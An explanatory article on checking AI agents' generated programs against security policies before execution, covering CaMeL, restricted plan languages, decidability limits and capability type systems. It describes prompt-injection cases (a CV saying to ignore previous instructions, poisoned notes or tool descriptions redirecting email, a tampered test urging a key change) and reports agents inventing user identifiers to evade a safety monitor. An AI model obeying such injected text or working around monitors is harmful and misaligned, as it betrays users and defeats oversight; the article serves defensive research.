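# Per-query verification of AI-written control programs before execution

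## Programs written for one request, and the check before they run

In per-query verification, a language model writes a short program to answer one request, and a machine checks that program before it runs. The method is used for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model (software trained to continue text) works on a task by calling tools. A tool is a function that reads data, such as a list of security alerts, or takes an action, such as sending a message, cutting a computer off from its network or moving a drone. Most agents choose these calls one at a time, but others first write a control program, or plan, that contains all the calls for the request. Trusted software called the checker accepts or rejects the plan based on the policy, a set of precise rules that every run of the plan must obey.

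### One call at a time, or a whole program

Usually, the model produces a small structured message that names one tool and its arguments. The surrounding software calls the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again to get the next call. Anthropic's documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees stayed within their budgets. Making the calls one at a time takes 20 runs of the model and adds thousands of expense items to its input. Instead, the model can write a single script that loops over the 20 names, filters the results and returns only the people who overspent. A script can also choose which tool to call based on an earlier result, without running the model again.

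Recent models write scripts well enough to make them a practical alternative to single tool calls. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 309 tasks from a standard benchmark of tool use, once with single calls and once with scripts. Eleven of the 14 did as well or better with scripts, and one, GPT-5.6-Sol, rose from 72.2% to 82.8%. The three that did worse were OpenAI models that wrote line breaks in a form Python rejects. The tools in this test were stand-ins that only recorded their arguments, so it measured whether models wrote the right calls and provides little evidence of how scripts handle unexpected data. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that single calls remain the dominant interface in deployed agents. Single calls also suit some tasks better. Anthropic lists scripts as a weak fit for tasks where each call depends on the model's reasoning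 about the previous result.

When a model picks tool calls one at a time, the third call does not exist until the second has returned, so a checker can judge only the current call and the ones before it. A program sets out every call it can make, with the order and the conditions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines a control-flow plan along these lines, as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order once the values that the tools return are given. Nobody knows those values beforehand, but the text of the program already contains the possible paths. A machine can therefore analyze the text against a rule such as "no payment before an approval" without running any tools. This stops being true if the program can generate and run further code of its own, which is one reason for restricting the language.

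### Prompt injection

Settling the program early also helps against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in data that an agent will read, to change what the agent does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides text in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may well comply, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and only predicts the next token, with no internal boundary between what the recruiter wants and what the candidate wrote.

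In SQL injection, the older attack in the article's title, an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Developers can properly fix this because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix and advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do.

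One such safeguard is to decide on all the calls before reading any data. If an agent picks calls one at a time, an attacker's instruction in the text it reads can lead to a tool call. If the program is written first, that text cannot change which calls it makes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The agent decides in advance on two calls, one to read the calendar and one to e-mail the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another call or recipient, but it can still change the body of the e-mail.

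### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", implements this idea. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models, one that acts and one that reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using the example of a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name.

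The planner model runs first and receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the notes. It writes a program in a cut-down version of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document, and sends it. Because the planner writes this code without seeing the data, it needs the format of each tool's results in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add that information to every tool description before their CaMeL agents performed reasonably.

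The reader model, which the CaMeL literature calls the quarantined model, reads the notes. It has no tools. The program calls it like any other function, passing it the text, a question and the required answer type, such as an e-mail address. The program stores the answer in a variable whose contents the planner model does not see.

A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program, and only the interpreter can call tools. It tracks which values derive from which others. Every value carries tags that record where it came from and who may read it, so an address extracted from the notes stays marked as coming from the notes. In security terms the address is tainted, meaning that it derives from an untrusted source. The CaMeL researchers call the tags capabilities, though they are closer to labels. In computer security, the older and stricter meaning of "capability" is an unforgeable value that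 lets its holder use a given tool or resource within a given scope.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against the policy, which in CaMeL is a set of small Python functions. Each function takes the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". Willison's original two-model design lacked this step, and the Bob example shows why it matters. An attacker who can write to the meeting notes can get the reader model to return the attacker's address, and the program then sends the document there, even though the program itself is correct. A policy that allows mail only to trusted addresses blocks the call or leaves the decision to the user.

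The guarantee from separating the two models is easy to overestimate. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, untrusted data can affect which branch of the existing program runs, but it cannot create a new path. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such defences, also concludes that an injection cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong, which the plan then uses. The policy therefore still has a lot to catch where a wrong argument to a permitted tool does serious harm.

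CaMeL also reduced task success when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on 112 professional tasks, each solved by several cooperating agents. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, even with no policy switched on. In a separate test with 949 attacked tasks per model, the share of successful attacks dropped from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent pasted text from a tool into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner model then treated the text as a trusted request. CaMeL's guarantee therefore depends on the planner receiving only trusted requests, and a careless connection between two agents is enough to break it.

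Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's task success on a set of banking tasks. They also point out that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, meaning a proof that its tracking catches every forbidden flow, and they found flows that it misses. One arises when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds. If a run skips the change, CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public, although its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false.

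### Generate, verify, execute

CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) argues for an earlier check, in a sequence it describes as "generate, verify, then execute". The model first writes the complete workflow in a restricted format. A verifier then compares the workflow with the policy, and the interpreter starts only if the workflow passes. The Java and .NET software platforms similarly check compiled code for type errors and illegal memory access before running it.

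The middle step catches problems that separating the planner from the reader cannot. Meijer imagines an agent that fetches and summarises a user's e-mail, and an attacker who has altered the description of the mail-fetching tool to add an instruction, supposedly for compliance reasons, to send a summary of all e-mails to an outside address as well. Because planner models read tool descriptions, the injection arrives before the program exists. The extra call becomes part of the plan, and a faithful interpreter would carry it out. If the policy forbids any flow from fetched mail into the body of a message to an outside recipient, a static analysis tool, which examines program text without running it, can find the offending path, and the workflow never starts. The same check works when there is no attack and the planner model has simply written a bad plan.

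Other safeguards act later. Logs show damage only after it has happened. Frequent consent requests train users to click "Allow". A run-time monitor can stop a forbidden call, but the calls before it have already taken effect. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), whose *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL to check plans in advance, mention another benefit of doing so. A rejected plan wastes no tool calls, and the planner model can be given the reason for the rejection and try again. Run-time checks are still needed because some facts, such as who can read a shared file at the moment of sending, exist only during the run. Meijer too expects to combine the two kinds of check.

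### Defending a headquarters network

When tools carry military authority, a mistake may be impossible to undo. A control program might silence a headquarters by disconnecting the wrong server, or give a drone a bad order that it carries out. Armed forces normally gain confidence in software through certification, in which assessors examine, test and approve one fixed version. They can't certify a program in advance if it was written seconds ago, and the next request will produce a different one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same mismatch in civilian computing. On a phone, a security policy governs an app with static code and a fixed set of tasks, whereas an agent receives a new task in natural language each time and needs different privileges for it. Assessors can still examine the parts that stay the same, which are the tools, the interpreter, the checker and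 the standing rules. But the program written for each request needs its own check, in whatever time the mission allows.

A hypothetical example makes this concrete. An agent defends the network of a military headquarters. It can isolate a host, which means cutting a computer's connections so that an intruder cannot use it to reach others. An officer tells the agent to deal with the open alerts, and the planner model writes this program:

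```python
ticket = open_ticket("Open alerts")
for alert in get_open_alerts():
    host = ask_reader("Which host is concerned?", alert, HostName)
    role = look_up_role(host)
    if role == "workstation":
        isolate_host(host)
    elif request_approval(host):
        isolate_host(host)
close_ticket(ticket)
```

The third line passes the text of an alert to the reader model and accepts only a host name in return. `look_up_role` consults the headquarters' inventory of machines. `request_approval` puts the case to a human and returns true only if that person grants it. The policy has three rules:

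- **R1:** The program isolates a host that is not a workstation only after approval.
- **R2:** The program isolates at most three hosts per request.
- **R3:** The program closes or escalates every ticket it opens.

R1 holds, provided the inventory is right and the approval tool works correctly, because the program has only two calls to `isolate_host`. One runs only if the host is a workstation, and the other only if approval has been granted. R2 fails because the program doesn't count isolations, so four alerts about four different workstations lead to four isolations. A trial run with two alerts would not have revealed this. A monitor with a counter could refuse the fourth isolation, but if that refusal ends the run, the ticket stays open, which violates R3. R3 depends on the program reaching its last line, so the ticket also stays open if `request_approval` waits forever for an absent officer.

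Prompt injection is possible here too, because alerts often contain text that an intruder controls, such as a file name or the subject line of an e-mail. The intruder cannot get a server isolated without approval, because the role comes from the inventory and belongs to the same host that the program would isolate. But the intruder could get the reader model to name a healthy workstation, and the program would then isolate it without breaking any rule. A CaMeL policy that accepts only trusted host names would prevent this, but it would also block every legitimate isolation in this program, because all the names come from the reader model.

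A fourth question, which the officer would probably ask first, is whether the host is really compromised. None of the three rules covers this, and it can't be settled from the program text because the answer depends on the state of the machine and on whether the alert was right. A plan that isolates three healthy workstations because of three false alerts, and then closes its ticket, obeys R1, R2 and R3.

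## Which properties can be decided, and why the plan language is restricted

The three rules for the network-defence program apply to every possible run, with any number of alerts and any answers from the reader model. A checker has to decide from the program text alone whether the program follows them. Whether it can depends on the kind of rule and on the language the planner model writes in.

### Kinds of property

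A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that could break the policy, provided the checker's stated assumptions hold. The network-defence program can break R2, the limit of three isolations, so a checker that accepted it would be unsound. Soundness is easy on its own, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. It is harder to also avoid false alarms, which are rejections of programs that would have obeyed the policy. Suppose the planner model adds a counter so that the program skips the isolation once the counter reaches three. The new program obeys R2, but a checker that ignores the values of variables would reject it because the isolation is inside a loop.

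R1 and R2 are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A run that breaks one does so at a definite moment, such as the fourth isolation, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. R3 is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. In this case, the program must close or escalate every ticket. While the program waits for an absent officer, the log can't establish that R3 has been broken, because the officer may still answer. If every run is certain to end, R3 is easier to check, because the checker only has to make sure that no run ends with an open ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that rules like R3 do not fit CaMeL's policy functions. Those functions check one call at a time, so a call that never happens triggers no check.

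Other rules concern several runs at once. Suppose the roles in the inventory are secret, because they would reveal to an intruder which machine is the command server. Suppose also that an outside contractor can read the tickets. The rule "secrets do not affect outputs" means that two runs that differ only in the roles must look the same to the contractor. The ticket's text satisfies this rule because it is always "Open alerts", but its closing time may not, because the program waits for approval only if a server is involved. A late closing therefore suggests that a server is involved. Computer scientists call such rules hyperproperties, and the log of a single run can't show a violation. The leak that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in CaMeL, where an unchanged variable reveals a secret condition, is also visible only when two runs are compared.

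### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Two theorems limit what a checker can do with programs in a general-purpose language such as Python. The first, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. This question is called the halting problem. The proof assumes that such an algorithm, `halts(p, x)`, exists. A programmer could then use it to write `contrary(p)`, which runs forever if `halts(p, p)` returns true and stops otherwise. When `contrary` receives its own text as input, it stops exactly when `halts` returns false, so `halts` is wrong about `contrary`, which contradicts the assumption.

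Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost every question about a program's behaviour. It concerns the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program produces for each input. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others do not. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether the name `isolate_host` occurs in it, which a simple search can check.

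The same limit applies to policies, even though they concern tool calls rather than a final output. If we take any program Q that calls no tools and append code that isolates four different hosts, the combined program breaks R2 exactly when Q halts. A checker that was always right about R2 would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Where the impossibility argument fails

A sceptic could turn these theorems into an argument against checking plans at all:

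1. The planner model may write any program in a general-purpose language.
2. Rules such as R2 are non-trivial properties of what programs do.
3. No algorithm decides such a property correctly for every program in such a language.
4. A useful checker must accept every program that obeys the policy and reject every program that does not.
5. Therefore no useful checker exists.

The conclusion follows, and the claims about the rules and the theorem are true. But a useful checker does not have to be right about every program, because it may reject any program it cannot decide. Given Q followed by four isolations, it can reject the plan without finding out whether Q stops. The rejection is a false alarm only if Q runs forever, and nobody wants to run a plan that never finishes.

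One has to measure how many sensible programs a cautious checker rejects. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a checker for Ansible, a language for configuring servers. Astrogator compares each model-written program with a formal statement of what the user wants. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones, so about one correct program in six went unverified. In an agent, each of these would require another attempt by the planner model or a referral to a human. That delay may be acceptable in an office but too long in a headquarters under attack.

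Whoever builds the agent can restrict the model to writing programs in a small language. Many languages designed for a single domain are not Turing complete, which means they cannot express every possible computation. Councilman and colleagues note that this can make verification more tractable. In a small enough language, Rice's theorem no longer applies, and a checker can decide some rules exactly, without approving any program that breaks them or rejecting any that follows them.

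Guaranteed termination does not make every property decidable. A program without loops could read several integers from its tools and isolate a host only if they satisfy a polynomial equation. No algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has an integer solution. The language therefore has to limit arithmetic as well, or the checker has to assume that the condition could be true or false, which leads to more false alarms.

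### What a restricted language leaves out

Designers remove unbounded loops and recursion to make sure programs end. A `while` loop can run forever, and so can a function that calls itself. A `for` loop over a finite list normally ends, but in Python the loop body can keep adding to the list. CaMeLoT, the checker by Nikolaou and colleagues, does not support such in-place changes and prompts the planner model to replace them. Linux similarly loads an eBPF program, a small program that runs inside the operating system's kernel, only if its verifier can establish that the program ends. Even with these restrictions, a plan ends only if the tools it calls return, and `request_approval` can wait forever unless it has its own time limit.

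A finite set of paths is a stronger guarantee than termination. In the network-defence program, each alert has three ways through the loop: the host is a workstation and the program isolates it, a human approves the isolation, or a human refuses it. Ten alerts give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, paths. The number of alerts has no upper limit, so neither does the number of paths. Fixing the number of rounds in the loop makes the set finite. The Soteria system restricts plans further, using an acyclic language in which no step can lead back to an earlier one. A checker can also keep the loop and merge all its rounds into one approximate model, but this causes false alarms.

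Reflection and dynamic code would hide tool calls from the checker. Reflection lets a program look up a function by a name computed at run time, and dynamic code, such as Python's `eval`, lets it run a string as code. If the network-defence program did either with the text of an alert, an intruder could choose the next tool or supply code for the program to run. Keeping the alert from the planner model would not prevent this. If the plan language excludes both features, every tool call appears in the program's text, and the checker can list them all.

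That list covers all of the program's effects only if the program has no other way to act. A plan that could import a network library could send data out without calling any tool, so restricted languages also remove direct access to files, networks and outside libraries.

Some tasks no longer fit the restricted language. "Watch this host until it reconnects" has no fixed number of rounds, so the plan needs a limit, or a separate service has to start a new request when the host returns. A plan cannot load a library for a file format that nobody expected. The most serious loss is in tasks where the right action depends on understanding the data. If an alert describes an unfamiliar attack, a plan written beforehand may not contain the right response. The program can pass the alert to the reader model, but it is limited to the questions and branches that the planner model has already written.

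### Three plan languages

CaMeL uses a subset of Python, and Meijer proposes workflows in JSON, a plain text format for structured data. In *TypeFly*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2023) designed a new language, MiniSpec, in which a language model writes short programs to fly a drone.

| Plan language | Repetition | What a plan can call | Use of a model during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's Python subset | Loops over lists, but no arbitrary `while` loops or uncontrolled `break` statements | Listed tools and the reader model | The reader model extracts values |
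| Meijer's JSON workflows | None in the published examples | Predefined tools | A tool, such as a summariser, may use a model |
| MiniSpec | Only a fixed number of rounds | Listed drone skills | `probe` asks a question, and `replan` requests a new plan |

One advantage of CaMeL's Python subset is that language models have seen a lot of Python. The subset still allows loops over lists of unknown length, so its programs can have an unlimited number of paths.

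In Meijer's format, each step gives a tool, its arguments, a name for the result and the next step. Software can analyse this structure directly and turn it into a plain-language explanation for the user. The format is wordy, taking about 30 lines for two tool calls and a return. A step could also lead back to an earlier one, so a checker would have to forbid or handle loops. Meijer acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had formally measured how writing a structured plan affects an agent's answers, though he saw strong indications that it helps. Patel and colleagues have since found that most models do better when they write ordinary scripts, but a restricted format may do worse.

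MiniSpec is the most restrictive in what a plan can express. This is its definition of a skill that scans the surroundings for an object:

```
8{?iv($1)==True{->True}tc(45)}->False
```

The program checks up to eight times whether the object is visible. If it is, the program returns true, and otherwise the drone turns 45 degrees clockwise. After a full circle without finding the object, the program returns false. The definition takes 18 tokens, against 41 for the same logic in Python. The plan language's grammar has no function definitions or arithmetic. Every plan therefore has a finite number of paths, and a checker could in principle examine them all to decide whether the plan satisfies any given rule about the order and number of calls. However, Chen and colleagues mainly wanted shorter response times, and TypeFly does not check plans against a policy.

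GPT-4 wrote plans in the language for a small indoor drone, which attempted 11 tasks ten times each. The drone completed ten of the tasks every time. One of these was to keep turning "until you see a person with a cup in hand", which could easily lead to an endless loop in an ordinary language. In the eleventh task, a chair blocked the drone's way to an apple, and it failed three of the ten runs.

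These results depended on querying the language model during the flight. The `probe` skill sends the model a question and a description of the current scene and returns a short answer, much as CaMeL's reader model does. Without `probe`, the planner could not produce a workable plan for three of the five tasks that needed it. The skill adds little difficulty for a checker, since its answer can only select among existing paths. The `replan` command is harder to check because it stops the program and has the model write a new one, which needs its own verdict. Without `replan`, however, the drone never reached the apple behind the chair. MiniSpec also doesn't limit the number of replans, so a task can go on indefinitely even though each plan ends.

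TypeFly also starts flying before the model has finished writing the plan, which conflicts with checking the whole plan first. Streaming and the shorter language, MiniSpec, together cut response times by up to 62% compared with Python. When the system waited for the complete plan, MiniSpec still cut them by up to 32%. A checker would eliminate the rest of the gain, because it cannot approve the first movement until the program is complete.

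### Verifying the layer, the program or the step

Engineers can also verify the software between the agent and its tools, and they need to do this only once. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) models the AI as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted types, then proves that the software produces only allowed effects for every possible sequence of actions, whatever the model's training or intentions. Rice's theorem allows such a proof about one particular program, because it rules out only a single algorithm for all programs.

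The proof compares an abstract description of the layer, which specifies safe behaviour, with a concrete one, which specifies how the layer operates. Both receive the same actions and must start in matching states. For each concrete step, there must be an abstract step with the same action, a corresponding effect and a matching next state. A refused action counts as a step without an effect. If the abstract step obeys the policy, the concrete step must obey it too. It follows by induction that the layer never breaks the policy.

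Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to check the proof. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, with four types of action. The policy allows file reads only inside a set workspace, allows calls only to tools on an approved list, and limits the number of steps.

A layer of this kind could use a counter to enforce R2 for every plan. The theorem applies to conditions on single steps and on what the layer has recorded so far, which suits safety properties. It does not cover R3 or rules that compare runs. The guarantee also requires every effect to pass through the layer, and it is weak if the permitted actions include running any shell command.

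The specification can also be wrong. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and in one configuration the template had no field for what the agent did. The model left the nearest field empty, so the safety condition held only because it had nothing to restrict. The specification still passed Dafny and all three of the researchers' quality tests.

Verifying the finished program can cover R3 and comparisons between runs, and any rejection comes before a tool has acted. But verification must be repeated for each request, and it requires a complete program. Checking each step as the agent chooses it avoids both problems but ignores later steps.

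In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and judged this step-by-step monitoring the most mature approach. In one study they highlight, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents made up user identifiers to get around the blocks and became stuck. The study tested only two open-weight models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its result as very low. A fixed plan cannot work around a refusal in this way, but a planner model that is told why the checker rejected its plan could similarly write a new one that passes without doing what the officer asked.

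### Sound checks on newly written plans

None of the 38 studies offered a soundness guarantee before execution for plans that an agent assembles dynamically. Dantas and colleagues call static checks "structurally inapplicable" to such agents. That is right for the agents they describe, which choose one action at a time, but static checks can apply to control programs because these are complete before the first tool call.

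The review gives some reason to think that such checks are practical. AgentProof, one of the tools it covers, analyses fixed workflows in under a second, even those with 5,000 nodes. Software could run a similar analysis on a new plan if it could extract the workflow reliably, and a restricted language makes that much easier. Plans in English are harder to check because a language model first has to translate them into a formal model. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, depending on the model. A checker that works from a bad translation may approve a dangerous plan. If the plan is already a program, deterministic software can do the translation, though somebody still has to formalise the policy.

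The review's main search ended on 29 May 2026, and a later repeat found ten relevant papers that it had missed. The 38 studies include neither CaMeL nor Meijer's proposal. CaMeLoT, which appeared in September 2026, is the most relevant to the finding. It builds a finite model of each new plan and checks it before any tool runs. The model allows every branch and loop to go either way and treats data of uncertain origin as tainted, so it should include every order of calls the real program could make. CaMeLoT narrows the gap for rules about the order of calls, but Nikolaou and colleagues support the design with tests rather than a soundness proof. They acknowledge that it may block too little when a rule depends on actual values or on who may read the data.

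## Type and capability checking

Type checking, the most familiar way to examine a program before it runs, can enforce rules such as R1. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a list of alerts or a host name, and each tool declares which types it accepts and returns. The checker derives the type of every expression from the types of its parts and rejects the program if a value appears where its type does not fit. If `isolate_host` accepts only a `HostName`, a plan that passes it a number or a whole alert never starts.

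The verdict holds for every run because the checker looks at types rather than particular values. This also causes false alarms, since a plan with one ill-typed call fails the check even if no run can reach that call.

### Types that carry a policy

Types can enforce where a program's data comes from. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an agent that compiles bibliographies in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. A library's fetch function returns each entry as a `Trusted Bib`, an abstract type whose values only that library can create. The function that writes to the output file accepts only this type. The agent's program can sort and filter the entries, but it cannot make one from text the model invented.

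On 100 tasks, the agent wrote 925 citations, none with a wrong author, year or DOI. A conventional agent with a search tool got 19 out of 1,002 wrong. The design guarantees the first result as long as DBLP is correct, so the 19 errors are more informative, because they show how often a model makes such mistakes when nothing prevents them.

Types can also restrict effects, meaning anything a program does besides computing a result. In Haskell, the language Zhou and colleagues use, a function that touches files or the network has a different type from one that only calculates. If the surrounding software requires the model's program to have type `Int`, a whole number, one that deletes the server's files before returning a number fails the check.

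### Object capabilities

In most software, a program can act on a resource just by naming it. Any plan that can call `isolate_host("mail-server")` can cut off the mail server. Security researchers call this ambient authority. It makes programs vulnerable to the confused-deputy problem, in which an outsider who lacks a permission tricks a program that has it into using it on a target the outsider chooses. An agent that reads alerts containing an intruder's text is exposed to this problem.

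Object capabilities combine the name and the permission in a single value. For example, a program receives an object that stands for one host, and only code holding that object can isolate the host. The program has to get the object from code that already holds it and can't create it from the host's name. A program that receives three such objects can therefore isolate only those three hosts.

Older capability languages enforce limits on capabilities while the program runs. Functions make these limits hard to check beforehand, because a function can use values from the code around its definition. Suppose `summarise` takes text and returns text. Its ordinary type is `String -> String`, whether it only shortens the text or also sends a copy over a network connection available where it was defined. If a plan passes secret text to `summarise`, the checker cannot tell these cases apart from the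 type alone, and would have to analyse the function's code and everything that code calls. But if the type also lists the capabilities that the function holds on to, the checker can decide whether to allow the call without that analysis.

### TACIT

Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language, has an experimental feature, capture checking, that adds such lists to types. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use it in TACIT, a system developed at the Swiss university EPFL. The agent submits short Scala programs, and TACIT runs only those that compile. Unlike CaMeL's planner model, the model in TACIT may read a tool's results before writing another program, so a malicious file can influence that program. TACIT doesn't prevent this influence, but every new program must pass the same check.

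The list of capabilities in a type is its capture set. A function of type `String ->{net} String` may use the capability `net`. A function of type `String -> String` has an empty capture set and is pure in Scala's terminology. It holds no capabilities, so it cannot print, write a file or send a message. A capture set may list more capabilities than the function uses, but never fewer. The compiler therefore accepts a function with a smaller capture set where the program allows a larger one, but not the reverse.

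TACIT protects confidential data with a wrapper type called `Classified`. The agent's program cannot take the content out of the wrapper. It can only give the wrapper's `map` method a pure function, which runs on the hidden content, and the result comes back wrapped. In one test run the agent tried to print a secret key:

```scala
githubKey.map { key =>
  println(s"GitHub API Key: $key")
}
```

The function in braces prints, which requires an output capability, so it is not pure and the compiler rejected the program. If the agent prints the wrapped value directly, the model receives only asterisks, while the user sees the content on a separate channel. The program can also have a trusted local model summarise the content, and the summary stays wrapped.

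Other permissions last only for one block of code. For example, `requestFileSystem("/data") { ... }` creates a capability for the `/data` directory, passes it to the code in braces, and cancels it when that code finishes. If the block returns a function that would use the capability to read a file later, the compiler rejects the program. The function's type must list the capability, but the type of the block's result cannot refer to something that exists only inside the block. The compiler does not check file paths, so the library tests each one at run time and stops the program if the path is outside `/data`. Permissions for network hosts and external commands work the same way.

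All of this would fail if a program could remove a capability from a type, and ordinary Scala has several ways to do that. Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation defines a subset for agent-written code with six restrictions:

- no unchecked type casts or pattern matches, which treat a value as having a type that the compiler has not confirmed
- no features from the compiler's module of unsafe operations
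- no annotations that switch checks off
- no reflection
- capture checking throughout, including for changes to variables
- no access to global objects unless they are safe themselves

A programmer can exempt library code by marking it `@assumeSafe` and taking responsibility for it. The documentation's example is a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message. Agents can call this function but not the unrestricted mailer behind it.

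Mistakes in exempted code undermine the guarantee, so this code belongs to the trusted computing base, along with the compiler, run-time system and local model. The basic type system of capture checking has computer-checked soundness proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own soundness argument. Scala's introduction to capture checking describes the feature as "still highly experimental and unstable", which matters to anyone who wants to certify the checker for military use.

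### Testing TACIT

Odersky and colleagues built a sample software project with a directory of secrets, including access keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, then added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be entitled to them, for a total of 131 trials. Each model ran the full set twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once without.

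| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapped | Trials without a leak, unwrapped | Ordinary tasks completed under attack, wrapped | Ordinary tasks completed under attack, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the injections but leaked secrets in two of the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in eight of those requests and in three injection trials. The 100% was expected, because the experiment measured whether secrets appeared in the agent's output, which the wrapper prevents. The result is evidence that the implementation works, but 131 trials could not establish a guarantee for all programs. Claude's lower task success without the wrapper may be an artefact, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an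 injection.

The restrictions did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed Scala programs than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the improvement to clearer return types and the compiler's error messages. On software repair tasks, MiniMax M2.5 did slightly worse, solving 41.7% instead of 43.3%.

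Odersky and colleagues also ported four sets of tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, and ran two models on them. Only one attack in 1,926 trials counted as successful. A user asked for a room in one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the second hotel as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues object that the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That is fair, but it also means that the type system does not protect against misleading text that a user may read and act on.

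The TACIT paper describes TACIT's task success on these sets as comparable to CaMeL's. That is generous for one of the models, o4-mini-high, which completed 52.9% of the office tasks with TACIT and 81.4% with CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

### Permissions from the surrounding code, or from a table

In TACIT, the agent's own program opens the blocks that grant file or network access. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, leaves that to the program surrounding the agent's code. A developer leaves a gap in a program and supplies a description of the task and the type of the result. When the run reaches the gap, a model writes the missing code, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had written it there. The new code can use only the variables and tools visible at that point,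 so the scope around the gap determines what it is permitted to do. If the developer provides a file reader and no network connection, the code can read the file but cannot send it anywhere.

LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100.

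Code generated in LACUNA may contain further gaps for the model to fill, so there is no complete plan before execution, which the other checks in this field rely on. Type checking still works. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs with these gaps, provided each generated piece passes the type checker before it runs. Their proof replaces each gap, starting from the innermost level of nesting, with an ordinary function of the same type that calls the model and checks the answer. But a checker that needs to see every call in advance cannot verify these programs.

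LACUNA's results are weaker than TACIT's. With the stronger of two models, it solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, while ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues still call these results "on par". Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Zhao and colleagues point out that the protection depends on how narrowly the developer sets the scope, and that a model can still misuse a capability its task needs.

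*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that divide a repair among several sub-agents. CapScope keeps the permissions outside both the program and the model. Before any sub-agent reads a file's contents, a model uses the user's request and the list of file names to propose permissions for the whole task. Ordinary software checks this proposal and freezes it as an upper limit. Each sub-agent then receives its own smaller set of permissions in a table it cannot change. Each entry combines a kind of effect, such as writing, with a scope predicate, a test on the arguments such as "the path lies under `src/`".

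CapScope applies these tests to each tool call when an agent makes it, so it is a run-time monitor and does not verify a program in advance. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an object-capability system, since the model still names resources with strings. CapScope's contribution is to give different agents different permissions. In their example, someone has tampered with a test so that its output contains an instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads this instruction but has no permission to write source files, while the sub-agent that repairs the code has that permission but does not read the test output.

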